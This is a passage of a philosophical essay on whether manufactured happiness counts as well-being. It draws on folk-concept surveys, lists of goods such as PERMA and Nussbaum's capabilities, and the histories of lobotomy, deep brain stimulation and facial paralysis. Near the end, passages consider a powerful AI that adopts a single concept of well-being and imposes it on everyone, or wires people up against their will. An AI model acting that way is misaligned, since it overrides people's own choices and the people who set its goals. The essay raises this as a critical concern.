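Phillips and his colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. In their fourth study, readers agreed just as strongly that a bad character "feels good" as that a good one does, and still rated the bad one less happy. But people can think that someone feels good on the surface but is in turmoil underneath. When participants in the first study explained why they had rated two characters differently, about 48% of the explanations mentioned a difference in the characters' states of mind, and only about 22% treated morality as directly relevant.

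Kneer and Haybron therefore looked for wrongdoing that an ordinary person could live with comfortably. They paired a slaveholder in the American South of the early 1800s, who is cheerful, untroubled and sleeps well, with a doctor of the same period whose life is just as pleasant. They also paired a tribal warrior who tortures captives with a trader who shows mercy. Of 164 participants, about four in five rated the good and the bad man equally happy, and the difference between the average ratings was small (*d* = 0.35). When asked directly what the word should mean, about four in five again said that calling someone happy describes only that person's state of mind.

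Michael Prinzing and Barbara Fredrickson tested the idea of hidden turmoil more directly in two experiments, summarised on the Cognitive Science Society's blog. People in the United States thought that characters who led morally bad lives had less inner harmony, and this statistically accounted for the lower happiness ratings they gave those characters. When people were told explicitly that a character was at peace, the effect of morality on the ratings disappeared.

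Together, the later experiments make it likely that most people use "happy" for a state of mind deeper than passing pleasure, and that a minority, perhaps a fifth to a third, also require some goodness. Whether people would call a patient with the electrode happy would then depend largely on what the current does. They might refuse if they imagined her feeling intense pleasure but wretched underneath. If the current also gave her calm and contentment, most of them would presumably call her happy.

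### Happy, doing well, and having a good life

They could say that without saying she was well off. In an early, informal survey, the philosopher Daniel Haybron described a man who thinks his life is going splendidly when it is going catastrophically. According to Knobe, people said that the man was happy but did not have well-being. In *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, Haybron took his surveys as some evidence that most people are not hedonists about well-being. He also warned that his methods were primitive and that the answers depend heavily on subtle differences in wording.

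His more careful work with Kneer gave a more mixed result. They described a cheerful, satisfied man whose family and friends secretly despise him, much like Nozick's deceived father, and asked people to rate his life before and after telling them of the deception. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the man's state of mind influenced the ratings most for every term, though the deception affected ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life" more than ratings of "happy". The public thus shares Nozick's view that contact with reality matters, but gives it less weight than he did.

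In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) asked 283 people to rate the slaveholder, the warrior, or a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country, each paired with a decent counterpart. Bad character greatly lowered the average ratings for "leads a good life" (*d* = 1.02). It only slightly lowered those for "is happy" (*d* = 0.36) and "is doing well" (*d* = 0.43), and about a quarter of the participants accounted for both of these smaller effects. People rated the wicked men near the bottom for moral goodness but around the midpoint for having a good life. Kneer and Haybron conclude that most people understand a good life to cover whatever matters in a life, including both morality and well-being.

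This may explain some of the appeal of Diener and Biswas-Diener's remark that people need to be happy for the right reasons. Many who agree with it could be thinking of a good life in the broad sense. A slaveholder is content for the wrong reasons, yet most people still think he is doing well. But Aliman and Kester use the remark to support a standard of well-being.

Bronsteen and colleagues tested whether the public has a pluralistic view of well-being. In their first study, 1,253 people read about the life of Richard, a painter, an investor or a footballer, and answered the question "How well did Richard's life go for him?" The stories varied his happiness, his success, or whether he had wanted that career. All three affected the ratings, happiness the most. Ratings rose from 3.86 when Richard was sad to 6.68 when he was happy, from 5.42 when he failed to 6.71 when he became famous, and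 from 5.59 when he had never wanted the career to 6.55 when he had always wanted it.

A second study, with 1,128 people, compared characters who had one good but lacked another. In one example, Jenny had always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. She was either a cheerful ballet teacher in a small town or a famous ballerina in Paris who was miserable. Happy people who lacked what they wanted scored 5.57, and unhappy people who had it scored 3.71. Happy people without success also scored higher than unhappy people with it, by 5.02 to 3.89.

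These figures support Aliman and Kester's claim that people want more than happiness, but they also imply that people would accept a good deal of happiness in exchange for other things. The exact trade-off is uncertain, because Bronsteen and colleagues admit that they can't be sure their happy characters were as happy as their successful ones were successful. A bigger problem with applying it to the electrode is that the ballet teacher's life also includes relationships and absorbing work. She enjoys her pupils and goes bowling with friends at weekends, so readers who rated her life highly were not rating a life of pleasure alone.

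### Plugging in and unplugging

The experience machine comes closer to such a life, and when researchers asked people Nozick's question, most said they would not connect, as he had guessed. In a survey that Dan Weijers published in 2014, about 84% refused. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 77% refused. But people who refuse may be showing what psychologists call status quo bias, a preference for the life they already have, whether or not it is real.

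Felipe De Brigard tested for it in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that a machine had produced their whole life so far and that they could now leave the machine. If everyone valued reality above all else, everyone would leave. When the real life was that of a prisoner, 87% chose to stay. When students were told nothing about the real life, 46% stayed, and when it was the life of a rich artist in Monaco, half did. In a further version, students learned only that reality was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% stayed. The first three groups had only about two dozen students each, so the difference between 46% and 50% is not meaningful. The much larger drop in preference for reality, from around 84% with the original question to around half with the reversed one, is harder to dismiss.

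Reversing the question still leaves a bias, now in favour of the machine. Weijers tried to remove it by asking what a stranger should do. The stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. Participants were told to ignore the effects on his family and to assume that the machine always works. A small majority, about 55%, favoured the machine.

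On these figures, attachment to the present state, together with worries about faulty machines and abandoned relatives, could account for about half of the refusals, though this estimate is rough because the studies used different people and different stories. That would leave a large group who prefer reality even when it is unfamiliar and less pleasant. People who choose to stay in the machine may also care about reality. Someone who stays to avoid waking up in prison shows only that they would not accept every hardship for the sake of reality, which is what a pluralist who counts contact with reality as one good among several would expect.

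Squeamishness about the apparatus may matter too. In *Nozick's Experience Machine*, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would plug into the machine, while 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. A larger majority accepted a pill that improved how well they functioned overall. A pill disrupts a person's present life less than a tank does, so status quo bias could explain part of the difference, but so could a dislike of tanks and wires. The electrode arouses the same dislike, and some of the horror at Bostrom's example may be horror at surgery. But the machine appears to offer novels to write and friends to make, which the electrode does not, so someone could happily enter the machine and still refuse the electrode.

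### From the word to the thing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the meaning of the word "happiness" from happiness itself. Surveys are good evidence of what the word means, at least to the people surveyed, who were mostly Americans recruited online. Kneer and Haybron note that "good life" may have no counterpart in many languages. Surveys can also show that philosophers are wrong to claim everyone shares their intuitions, or that an intuition shifts with details that ought not to matter. If people's verdict on the experience machine depends on whether they start inside or outside it, Nozick's original version is weaker evidence against hedonism than it seemed, and the reversed version is no better as evidence for it.

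How much ordinary opinion counts as evidence about what is good for people is disputed. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao consider the objection that nobody revises a theory in physics because the public finds it odd. They reply that physicists have experiments, whereas philosophers of happiness already rely on ordinary intuitions and have little to replace them with. Bronsteen and colleagues add that a theory that identifies the good with something no actual person cares about would have trouble explaining why anyone should pursue it. Both arguments give opinion some weight, but neither makes it decisive. A majority can be wrong about what benefits people, and the hedonist can say that this majority is wrong about success and deception.

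Even if most people would call a state happiness whatever its origin, it doesn't follow that happiness of every origin is equally good for a person. According to a review of *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Haybron thinks that someone who is on the experience machine or has been brainwashed can be happy, but that truly valuable happiness fulfils a person's emotional nature. He can therefore agree with the public that the electrode patient is happy and still deny that her happiness is as valuable as other people's.

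## Choosing the list of goods and running the cases through it

A pluralist can point to what the electrode patient's life lacks without deciding how valuable her happiness is. Whether that works depends on which goods are on the list. Psychologists and philosophers have drawn up many lists for different purposes, and they disagree about control over one's own life and the state of one's body, both of which bear directly on a forced operation.

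### What the lists contain

The items in subjective well-being are all states of mind. In *Flourish*, Seligman explains why he came to want a broader list. He reports that, on average, people's mood when asked determines over 70% of how satisfied with life they say they are. A government that tried to maximise satisfaction would therefore favour cheerful people, and might build a circus instead of a library. His earlier theory already included engagement and meaning, but a student told him that it left out success and mastery, which people also pursue for their own sake. He added accomplishment in response, and also added relationships.

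Seligman sets three tests for an element of PERMA. It must contribute to well-being. Many people must pursue it for its own sake, not merely to get one of the others. And psychologists must be able to define and measure it independently of the others. He admits he can't be certain relationships pass the second test, because every good relationship he knows of also brings pleasure, engagement, meaning or accomplishment. He keeps relationships on the list partly because of arguments about human evolution.

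People can be wrong about some of these elements. Seligman defines meaning as belonging to and serving something you believe is bigger than yourself, and his example of a mistake is an all-night student conversation that seemed profound only because the speaker was high on marijuana. Seligman (2011) adds that people can also be deluded about their relationships and accomplishments, and concludes that well-being "cannot exist just in your own head". Someone in Nozick's tank would therefore do badly on three of the five elements, though she could have a perfect score for subjective well-being. Seligman makes an exception for positive emotion because, he writes, nobody can be wrong about their own pleasure or comfort.

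Seligman calls his theory one of uncoerced choice and says that its five elements are what free people choose for their own sake. He uses free choice to select the elements but doesn't include it among them, so a pianist whose parents forced her to practise can have as much accomplishment as one who loved practising from the start.

Other psychologists do include autonomy, though they mean different things by it. Ryff (2013), in *Psychological Well-Being Revisited*, describes six dimensions of well-being: autonomy, environmental mastery (managing one's everyday life), personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life, and self-acceptance. An autonomous person in this sense resists social pressure and judges herself by her own standards. That is a character trait, and a woman might well keep it after an operation she had fought against. In self-determination theory, the psychologists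 Edward Deci and Richard Ryan identify three basic needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (closeness to others). Here autonomy is the experience of acting willingly. Deci and Ryan think people must satisfy these needs to have well-being, which is slightly different from saying that well-being consists in satisfying them.

The philosopher Brad Hooker gives autonomy a more demanding sense. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, he defends an objective list of goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He says a person has autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options, chooses among them by her own value judgements, and has thought about those judgements at least once. She lacks it if another person or a brain injury controls her judgements, or if a brain injury prevents her from assessing them.

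None of these lists mentions the body, but one of Diener and Biswas-Diener's eight components of psychological wealth is physical and mental health. None of the other seven concerns freedom.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes both the body and freedom. Her ten "central capabilities", which Levine lists in *introducing the Capabilities Approach*, are things that people should be able to do or be. Two of them, bodily health and bodily integrity, concern the body. Bodily integrity includes being able to move about freely and being secure against violent assault. The others are a life of normal length, the use of one's senses and mind, emotions, practical reason (being able to form one's own idea of a good life and reflect on it), play, ties to other people, a relationship with other species, and control over one's surroundings. Nussbaum's purpose differs from the psychologists'. In *Human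 Dignity and Political Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2008) presents the ten as opportunities that a minimally just society makes available to every citizen, up to some threshold, not as a full list of what makes a life go well.

### How the cases fare

In the table below, the electrode, the lobotomy and the fixed smile are all forced on the person. The electrode is an implant whose current produces lasting pleasure and contentment. The fixed smile is a paralysis of the face that doesn't directly affect the person's feelings. A case fails *by definition* if this description is enough to show that the person lacks something on the list. It fails *through effects* if she lacks something only because of the procedure's probable effects on her life afterwards, such as cutting her off from her friends. It passes if she would probably still do well on every item.

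| List | Autonomy | The body | Electrode | Lobotomy | Fixed smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective well-being | No | No | Passes | Fails through effects | Fails through effects |
| PERMA | No | No | Fails through effects | Fails through effects | Fails through effects |
| Psychological wealth | No | Health | Fails through effects | Fails by definition | Fails by definition |
| Ryff's six dimensions | Yes, as a trait | No | Fails through effects | Fails through effects | Fails through effects |
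| Self-determination theory | Yes, as an experience | No | Fails through effects | Fails through effects | Fails through effects |
| Hooker's list | Yes, as reflective choice | No | Fails through effects | Fails through effects | Fails through effects |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Yes, as practical reason | Health and integrity | Fails by definition | Fails by definition | Fails by definition |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The lobotomy and the smile fail by definition on psychological wealth only if destroying healthy brain tissue or paralysing healthy muscles is automatically a loss of health, as it seems to be. An implanted wire, like a pacemaker, need not make anyone ill. Holding someone down frustrates her need for autonomy while it lasts, but the table concerns her life afterwards. The lobotomy also comes close to failing by definition on Hooker's list. If doctors find that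 the damage has taken away the patient's ability to assess her own values, she lacks autonomy however contented she is. A contented lobotomy patient would still pass on subjective well-being.

All three cases fail on PERMA, so Aliman and Kester reach the right verdict. But the cases fail only because of the interventions' effects, since neither force nor surgery directly lowers any of the five elements. How badly an electric current or a surgical cut damages someone's relationships or work is a medical question, and if a surgeon found a way to avoid the damage, PERMA's supporters would have no objection. Aliman and Kester were therefore right to use the word "implausible". A low score on one element also need not be decisive, since that depends on how the elements trade off against each other.

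Nussbaum's list rules out forced happiness most firmly because it includes bodily integrity, but that objection depends on the force, and nobody has assaulted a patient who asks for the wire. Since capabilities are opportunities, she also loses nothing on the list if she could still see her friends but never does. The list would rule out her case only if the current took away her ability to feel other emotions or to think about how to live.

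Bodily integrity would be easy to add to PERMA, but it may not belong on a list of what makes a life go well. Hooker decides such questions by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the good in question. If that life seems better for the person living it, and no other good explains the difference, the good goes on the list. To test bodily integrity, we can compare two women who are alike in their feelings, friendships, knowledge, achievements and control over their lives. During a routine operation, a surgeon secretly put an inert chip in the second woman's skull, and nobody ever found out. The surgeon wronged her, but it is hard to say whether her life went any worse. If it didn't, bodily integrity is better treated as a limit on what other people may do to her than as part of her well-being. Nussbaum doesn't have to settle this, because she is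 listing what a society owes its citizens.

### What else she has, and why she is happy

Even a much longer list of goods could fail to address the remark about right reasons. The added goods cover what else a person has besides happiness, whereas the right-reasons condition concerns why she is happy, and she could do well on either count and badly on the other.

Imagine two sisters, Ana and Beth, who have equally close friends, equally useful work and equal success in it. Ana is cheerful because of these things. Beth takes no pleasure in them, but a device in her brain makes her exactly as cheerful as Ana. Both could get full marks on every element of PERMA, including positive emotion, which depends only on how they feel. Yet only Ana's happiness comes from her friends, work and success. Perhaps Beth's friendships can't really be close if she takes no pleasure in them, but then close friendship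 includes enjoying the friend's company, and the right-reasons condition has become part of the relationships element.

Seligman can't easily close this gap, because his third test requires him to define each element independently of the others. If positive emotion counted only when it came from relationships, meaning or accomplishment, he could no longer define it without mentioning them.

Diener and Biswas-Diener mix two descriptions of psychological wealth. One is a list of eight components, with happiness and loving relationships as separate entries. Beth has both, and nothing in the list excludes the electrode by definition. But they also describe psychological wealth as happiness *due to* intimate relationships, meaningful goals and so on. That description would exclude Beth's happiness by definition, because it is due to the electrode.

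Hooker argues that innocent pleasure adds to well-being even when it comes from something trivial, a false belief or a bodily urge. He imagines that a man called Ajay discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed, or starts to have unusually pleasant dreams. Ajay's life becomes a little better, though he achieves nothing more. By the same reasoning, the current adds something to the electrode patient's well-being, so Hooker would have to base any objection on what she loses. He suggests that perhaps no amount of passive pleasure is worth a significant amount of the other goods, in which case her loss would outweigh the pleasure.

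### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Closing the gap requires a theory that connects the items on the list. Philosophers call such theories hybrid, because they require both something worthwhile and the right attitude towards it. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) names Derek Parfit, Joseph Raz, Robert Adams and Stephen Darwall among the philosophers who have proposed hybrid theories, and classifies Feldman's desert-adjusted hedonism as hybrid too.

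On Raz's version, which Hooker discusses at length, well-being consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. A person who succeeds at something worthless is no better off, even if she believes it is valuable. Raz also denies that every pleasure contributes to well-being. Enjoying the sun on a beach or the sight of a pretty rose does not make his life better unless he is the kind of person who makes room in his life for beaches or flowers. Pleasure from a current that someone else has switched on has even less to do with any goal of the patient's, so on Raz's view it should add nothing to her well-being.

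A simple formula shows how this differs from an ordinary list. Let *P* be a person's pleasure from all sources. Let *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on be the amounts of various worthwhile things in her life, and let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be numbers between 0 and 1 for how fully she enjoys each of them. Her well-being *W* is then:

Separate items: *W* = *P* + *G*₁ + *G*₂ + …

Hybrid: *W* = *E*₁*G*₁ + *E*₂*G*₂ + …

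Suppose each sister has friendships worth 5, work worth 5 and pleasure worth 10. If the items are counted separately, each sister scores 20. On the hybrid formula, Ana scores 10 if she fully enjoys her friends and her work, while Beth scores 0 however strong the current is.

Hooker thinks such theories exclude too much. Ajay's nightly drink would not count, and neither would any good that a person fails to appreciate. Hooker describes a woman who resents a relationship for years before she realises it was one of the most significant things in her life. She may then think she had been better off all along than she knew, and Hooker believes this could be true even if she had died without realising it. He concludes that each good adds something separately, but that the best life combines them. This compromise seems more plausible than either formula, and it would put Beth below Ana but above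 where she would be without the device. Accepting it also means giving up the claim that manufactured happiness is worthless.

Hybrid theories are also limited because they concern what a person enjoys, not what makes her enjoy it. Suppose engineers adjust Beth's device so that she takes as much pleasure in her friends and her work as Ana does. She now enjoys what is worth enjoying, and scores 10. Anyone who still objects needs something closer to Kahane's idea that people should respond to their reasons and not merely conform to them. But it isn't obvious that anyone should object. An antidepressant can help people enjoy their friends again, and few would say that this enjoyment doesn't count. If Beth could enjoy nothing before, the adjusted device looks more like a treatment than like Bostrom's electrode.

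### Objections to lists

Lists of goods are often criticized as arbitrary. Hooker leaves moral goodness off his list because we feel sorry for people who lack friends or pleasure but not for people who fail to live morally good lives. Mitchell and Alexandrova, in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, cite a list by the philosopher Guy Fletcher that includes virtue and self-respect but omits knowledge and autonomy. Hooker's comparison of two lives gives people a way to argue about such differences, but it depends on intuitions and gives people who don't share them no reason to change their minds. Psychologists face a similar criticism, cited by Martela (2025), that they rushed to create measures before settling what the key concepts meant.

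The psychologist Todd Kashdan called PERMA's elements arbitrary and saw no way to choose between PERMA and a theory with 196 elements. He and his colleagues had measured both PERMA and subjective well-being in 517 people recruited online. The two scores correlated at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, and the five elements correlated with one another at 0.61 on average. Kashdan concluded that PERMA was redundant.

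Seligman (2018), in *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, answers with an analogy from baseball. Fans' overall ratings of a pitcher might almost perfectly match a combination of their ratings for his fastball, curveball and knuckleball. But a coach who ignored the separate pitches could only tell him to pitch well, just as a psychologist who ignored the elements of well-being could only tell clients to be more satisfied with their lives. Seligman adds that a good list should be short and suggest ways to improve people's lives. He admits PERMA is not exhaustive, and mentions health, vitality and responsibility as possible additions.

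This is a good defence of PERMA as a guide for psychologists, but it weakens the case for using PERMA to rule out the electrode. Seligman now thinks that subjective well-being is probably the "final common path" of the elements, and he takes the correlation to confirm the economist Richard Layard's view that "well-being simply amounts to happiness". He also cites it as evidence that the elements contribute to well-being. If they contribute only by producing subjective well-being, a current that produced it directly would make them unnecessary. Seligman does not go that far, since he still requires that many people pursue each element for its own sake. Nor does the correlation show that an electrode patient would do well on PERMA. Having friends and a purpose usually goes with being happy, but the current would produce happiness without them. The two questionnaires also overlapped, which would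 have raised the correlation.

Another objection is that lists disregard what a person cares about. Someone who loves solitude may not see why a lack of friends should count against him. Sumner, whom Raibley quotes, required any theory of well-being to "make your well-being depend on your own concerns". In the Positive Psychology Center's *PERMA™ Theory of Well-Being and PERMA™ Workshops*, Seligman's colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reply that people draw well-being from each element to different degrees, and that their approach is "descriptive, not prescriptive". That may satisfy a client, who can ignore a psychologist's advice, but it doesn't help if PERMA becomes the goal of a machine that acts on everyone's behalf, because a goal is prescriptive. Hooker replies more convincingly that people can be wrong about what benefits them, as the woman who resented her relationship was.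 A list that includes autonomy also gives the solitary man some credit for living as he chooses.

Raibley takes Sumner's condition more seriously and does without a list. He imagines a woman who finds the idea of artificial ecstasy repugnant, but is forced or tricked into spending the rest of her life on an electrical stimulator. Standard hedonists must say that her life goes fantastically well. They can't reply that the thought of her neglected family would pain her, because pleasure that intense drives out other thoughts. Raibley proposes instead that people do well to the extent that they realise their own values, meaning the things they favour with an attitude they stably identify with, and keep the physical and mental capacities that make them likely to succeed. The woman on the stimulator does neither, and Raibley can say so without deciding for her what is worthwhile. But if a machine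 could also make her value the stimulator and identify with valuing it, Raibley, like the desire theorists, would have to choose between her attitudes before and after the operation.

Lists also raise the question of who should write them. Nussbaum (2011) points out in *Creating Capabilities* that the economist Amartya Sen, who is as closely linked with capabilities as she is, does not use a specific list. Nussbaum limits the authority of her own list by asking governments to secure opportunities, which people are free not to use.

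The question is more pressing now that some researchers propose flourishing as an aim for AI. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They draw on the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for a list of what flourishing covers: physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. Autonomy is missing from this list too, but they bring it in by insisting that individuals and communities decide for themselves what a system should pursue. Otherwise, they warn, it could push people towards a narrow set of values and justify this as benevolence. A system that obeyed this requirement could not wire people up against their will, but the list would contribute little to that protection, which would come from the rule about who sets the goal.

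Mitchell and Alexandrova defend pluralism itself, in two forms. One is constitutive pluralism, the view that well-being has several irreducible parts. Aliman and Kester need this view. Mitchell and Alexandrova think most philosophers of well-being accept it in some sense, because theories with a single good have implausible results. For example, if well-being were only the satisfaction of desires, a heroin addict's next fix would be good for him.

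Conceptual pluralists go further and deny that "well-being" means the same thing in every context. A nurse who cares for dying patients and an urban planner may both want to improve people's well-being, but the nurse would learn nothing useful by assessing a patient's access to sports facilities. Mitchell and Alexandrova favour this view, and are unconvinced by short lists of narrowly defined goods that come with strict rules for applying them everywhere. Their argument supports having several elements but counts against making PERMA, or any other fixed list, the goal for all of humanity.

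Conceptual pluralism works well enough for researchers, who can argue about which concept of well-being suits their purpose and can ask the people they study. Leaving that choice to a powerful machine would be risky. For someone dying in severe pain, comfort may matter more than almost anything else, and an electrode that provided it might be very welcome. A machine that could choose its own concept of well-being might take the one that suits this patient and apply it to everyone.

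## What the procedures do to people, and what a questionnaire would record

A forced lobotomy or an electrode fails on PERMA only if it leaves people with worse relationships, less absorbing work or a weaker sense of purpose. In the middle of the twentieth century, doctors cut the frontal lobes of tens of thousands of patients, and they have since put stimulating electrodes in the brains of many others. Some people also live with faces, or whole bodies, that they can't move. Few of these people resemble the healthy population that Bostrom and Yampolskiy imagine, because the surgical patients were nearly all ill before their operations, but their histories are still the best evidence of what the procedures would do.

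### Lobotomy

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935 and called it leucotomy. The American neurologist Walter Freeman and the surgeon James Watts adopted it the next year and called their version lobotomy. In 1942 they reported that 63% of their first 200 patients had improved, 23% had not changed and 14% had got worse. Freeman continued for much longer than Watts, and his *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956* covers 3,000 patients. Five to ten years after a prefrontal lobotomy, about 70% of those with schizophrenia, 80% of those with mood disorders and 90% of those with neuroses were functioning outside hospital.

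Freeman was the operation's chief promoter, but some of his own findings give reason for caution. Private patients did twice as well as patients in state hospitals. Hospitals also released many more people when they chose patients with release in mind and got relatives to help with convalescence. Much of the success may therefore have depended on who the patients were and whether they had relatives to help them at home.

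Results in Britain were less impressive. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of treatment in Devon's mental hospitals, reports that over 10,000 people in England and Wales had the operation between 1942 and 1954, and that more than 40% recovered or improved greatly. That figure comes from a 1961 survey by Tooth and Newton, which was too early to show the long-term effects. *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) gives more detail on patients in Bristol's mental hospitals. A year after the operation, 9% had gone home recovered and about 21% had gone home with some relief. Another 35% were better but still in hospital, 31% were no better, and the rest had died. The operation itself killed five of the 178, or 2.8%, a rate that would mean more than 200 million deaths if everyone alive had it.

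It is hard to know how many of these patients would have improved anyway. Hare had no comparison group, though doctors in Britain usually chose patients who seemed to have almost no chance of recovering without surgery. *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients* included a comparison group. About 37% of its operated patients left hospital, and 10% to 15% of patients developed seizures. In at least one other comparison, patients who had the operation recovered no more often than doctors would have expected without it.

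Leaving hospital is also a poor guide to how someone's life is going. *Results of Leucotomy* reviews a follow-up by the psychiatrist Maurice Partridge, who examined 300 patients one and a half to three years after surgery. Of the 85 with mood disorders, 54 recovered and 15 improved. Yet Partridge found some impairment of personality in practically every patient. The reviewer thought the benefits justified this, since nearly all the patients had been severely ill and unable to manage for a long time. A healthy person forced to have the operation would suffer the same impairment without being relieved of any illness.

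The impairment mostly affected initiative. *Family influence and psychiatric care* quotes a remark that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality". *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* lists lack of will, indifference, loss of control over social behaviour, and trouble with planning. More precise surgery has not always avoided this. Surgeons at the Karolinska Hospital in Stockholm treated 26 people with severe anxiety between 1975 and 1991 by making small lesions with heat. Their anxiety fell and stayed lower on average, but seven had marked side effects, mainly apathy and difficulty organising what they did.

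Formal tests could miss all of this, because a person can do well on a memory test and still have no wish to get out of a chair. In 1947 the Columbia-Greystone project, at a state hospital in New Jersey, compared 24 patients who had brain surgery with 24 who did not. Most of the operations removed small areas of the frontal cortex. The project's psychologists tested 19 of the operated patients thoroughly and found no lasting loss of memory, learning or intellect in any of them. Some did better on memory tests.

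On this evidence, Aliman and Kester are probably right that a lobotomy would fail PERMA. People who no longer start things or make plans will find it hard to accomplish much or become absorbed in work, and their sense of purpose is unlikely to last. The relationships element is less certain. Freeman and Watts compared the early period after the operation to a surgically induced childhood, and many of their patients went home to relatives who looked after them. Such a patient may have people who love her, although she can do much less for them than before.

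### Current in the brain

The electrode cases assume that a current can produce lasting pleasure and contentment. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, did more than anyone to test this on people. From 1950 he implanted electrodes in patients with schizophrenia, epilepsy and other conditions. In 1963 he described two men he had given portable stimulators with three buttons, each connected to a different part of the brain. One, who had narcolepsy, kept himself awake with a button that gave him pleasant, faintly sexual feelings. The other, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable. He said it almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing it in the hope of remembering.

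If Heath had only counted presses, he would have concluded that the second man was pressing for what he enjoyed most. Press counts could be just as misleading for Heath's best-known patient, a young man called B-19, who stimulated himself up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took the device away. Heath and his colleague Charles Moan, who were trying to change B-19's homosexuality, reported that he felt overwhelming euphoria. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge doubts that the electrodes gave as much pleasure as people assume. He distinguishes wanting from liking, and thinks a current may make people desperate to press again without making them enjoy it much. Olds and Milner's lever-pressing rats may also have wanted the stimulation more than they liked it.

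In 1986, Russell Portenoy and his colleagues described a woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations, and eventually she stimulated herself all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, tampered with the device to make it stronger, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her family to keep the device from her, but soon demanded it back. She also had frequent attacks of anxiety.

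She would score poorly on every element of PERMA. Her positive emotion is doubtful, and her relationships and activities suffered badly. A hedonist could also condemn her condition because it involved so much anxiety. Her case therefore doesn't help show that a pluralistic criterion is better than a measure of happiness, since she would do badly by either.

Stimulation today is usually much milder. In deep brain stimulation, doctors place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device under the skin, which delivers a constant, adjustable current. *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that doctors are far from understanding how this works, and that the current changes activity well beyond the area it is aimed at. Doctors use it for depression only experimentally, in patients for whom other treatments have failed. One target is the nucleus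 accumbens, part of the brain's reward system.

In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discuss a German patient with an electrode there. He had obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. While doctors were adjusting the voltage, he became very happy, and at a higher setting he felt so flooded with happiness that he was afraid it would get out of hand. He and the doctors agreed on a moderate level. The next day he asked whether he could go home feeling slightly happier, and the doctor refused.

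The doctor was not obviously right. The patient was not delirious, he was asking for a small increase, and doctors readily increase the dose of a painkiller for a patient still in some pain. But he was no longer ill in the relevant respect, the higher settings had frightened him, and a mood already near its ceiling leaves little room for good news to improve it. The current was also already influencing his brain when he made the request. If the doctors had left the voltage high for a week before asking him, he might have insisted on keeping it there, so anyone who wants to respect his judgement has to decide at which voltage to ask him.

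Even at ordinary settings, stimulation can affect more than mood. *Losing Meaning* notes that some patients have reported alienation, more impulsive behaviour, less vitality or "feeling like a robot". Researchers disagree about how common such changes are and whether the stimulation causes them. The paper argues that a fast and extensive change can make a patient lose the meaning she had found in her life, even when the treatment is meant to change her personality. If that is right, the meaning element of PERMA may decline even though her mood improves.

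But many people with Parkinson's disease have electrodes that make it easier to see their friends and do their jobs. Whether someone with an electrode fails PERMA depends on where it is, how strong the current is and who controls it. Portenoy's patient fails, while a man whose depression lifts may pass easily. Bostrom's machine leaves the current on permanently at whatever level makes people happiest, which is closer to the case of Portenoy's patient than to his.

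### Faces and bodies that don't move

People with Moebius syndrome are born with paralysed faces, usually on both sides, because two of the nerves that serve the head have not developed properly. Unlike Bostrom's beaming population, they can't smile, but in both cases an observer can't tell from the face what the person feels.

The evidence about their well-being is mixed. *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport* cites a study by Briegel in which people with the syndrome were less satisfied with life and more prone to distress. It also cites a larger study in which Bogart and Matsumoto compared 37 Americans who had the syndrome with 37 similar people who did not. On average, the two groups were equally anxious and depressed, but the people with the syndrome had lower social competence. *A Systematic Review of the Psychosocial Adjustment of Children and Adolescents* found only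 five studies of children. Social difficulties were common in those studies, but in one the children reported less depression than the general population.

People who lose the use of their face later in life seem to find it harder. *A Comprehensive Approach to Facial Reanimation* cites a study of 103 people with facial palsy, in which nearly a third had substantial anxiety and a similar share had substantial depression. They often faced stares and unwanted comments. Bostrom's victims would also lose a working face, but so would everyone around them, so they might suffer less from being stared at and more from being unable to read each other. A permanent smile at a funeral is probably worse than no expression because it is misleading. People with Moebius syndrome can train themselves to compensate for a still face, which improves their rapport with others. A population with fixed smiles would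 presumably learn to rely more on voices and gestures.

A forced smile may do little to improve how a person feels. Psychologists have long suspected that facial expressions affect emotion. In a famous 1988 experiment, Fritz Strack and his colleagues asked people to hold a pen either between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen between their teeth found cartoons funnier. Seventeen research groups later repeated the experiment with 1,894 participants. *Kinds of Replication* reports that the average difference in amusement between the two conditions was only 0.03 of a point, which was not statistically discernible.

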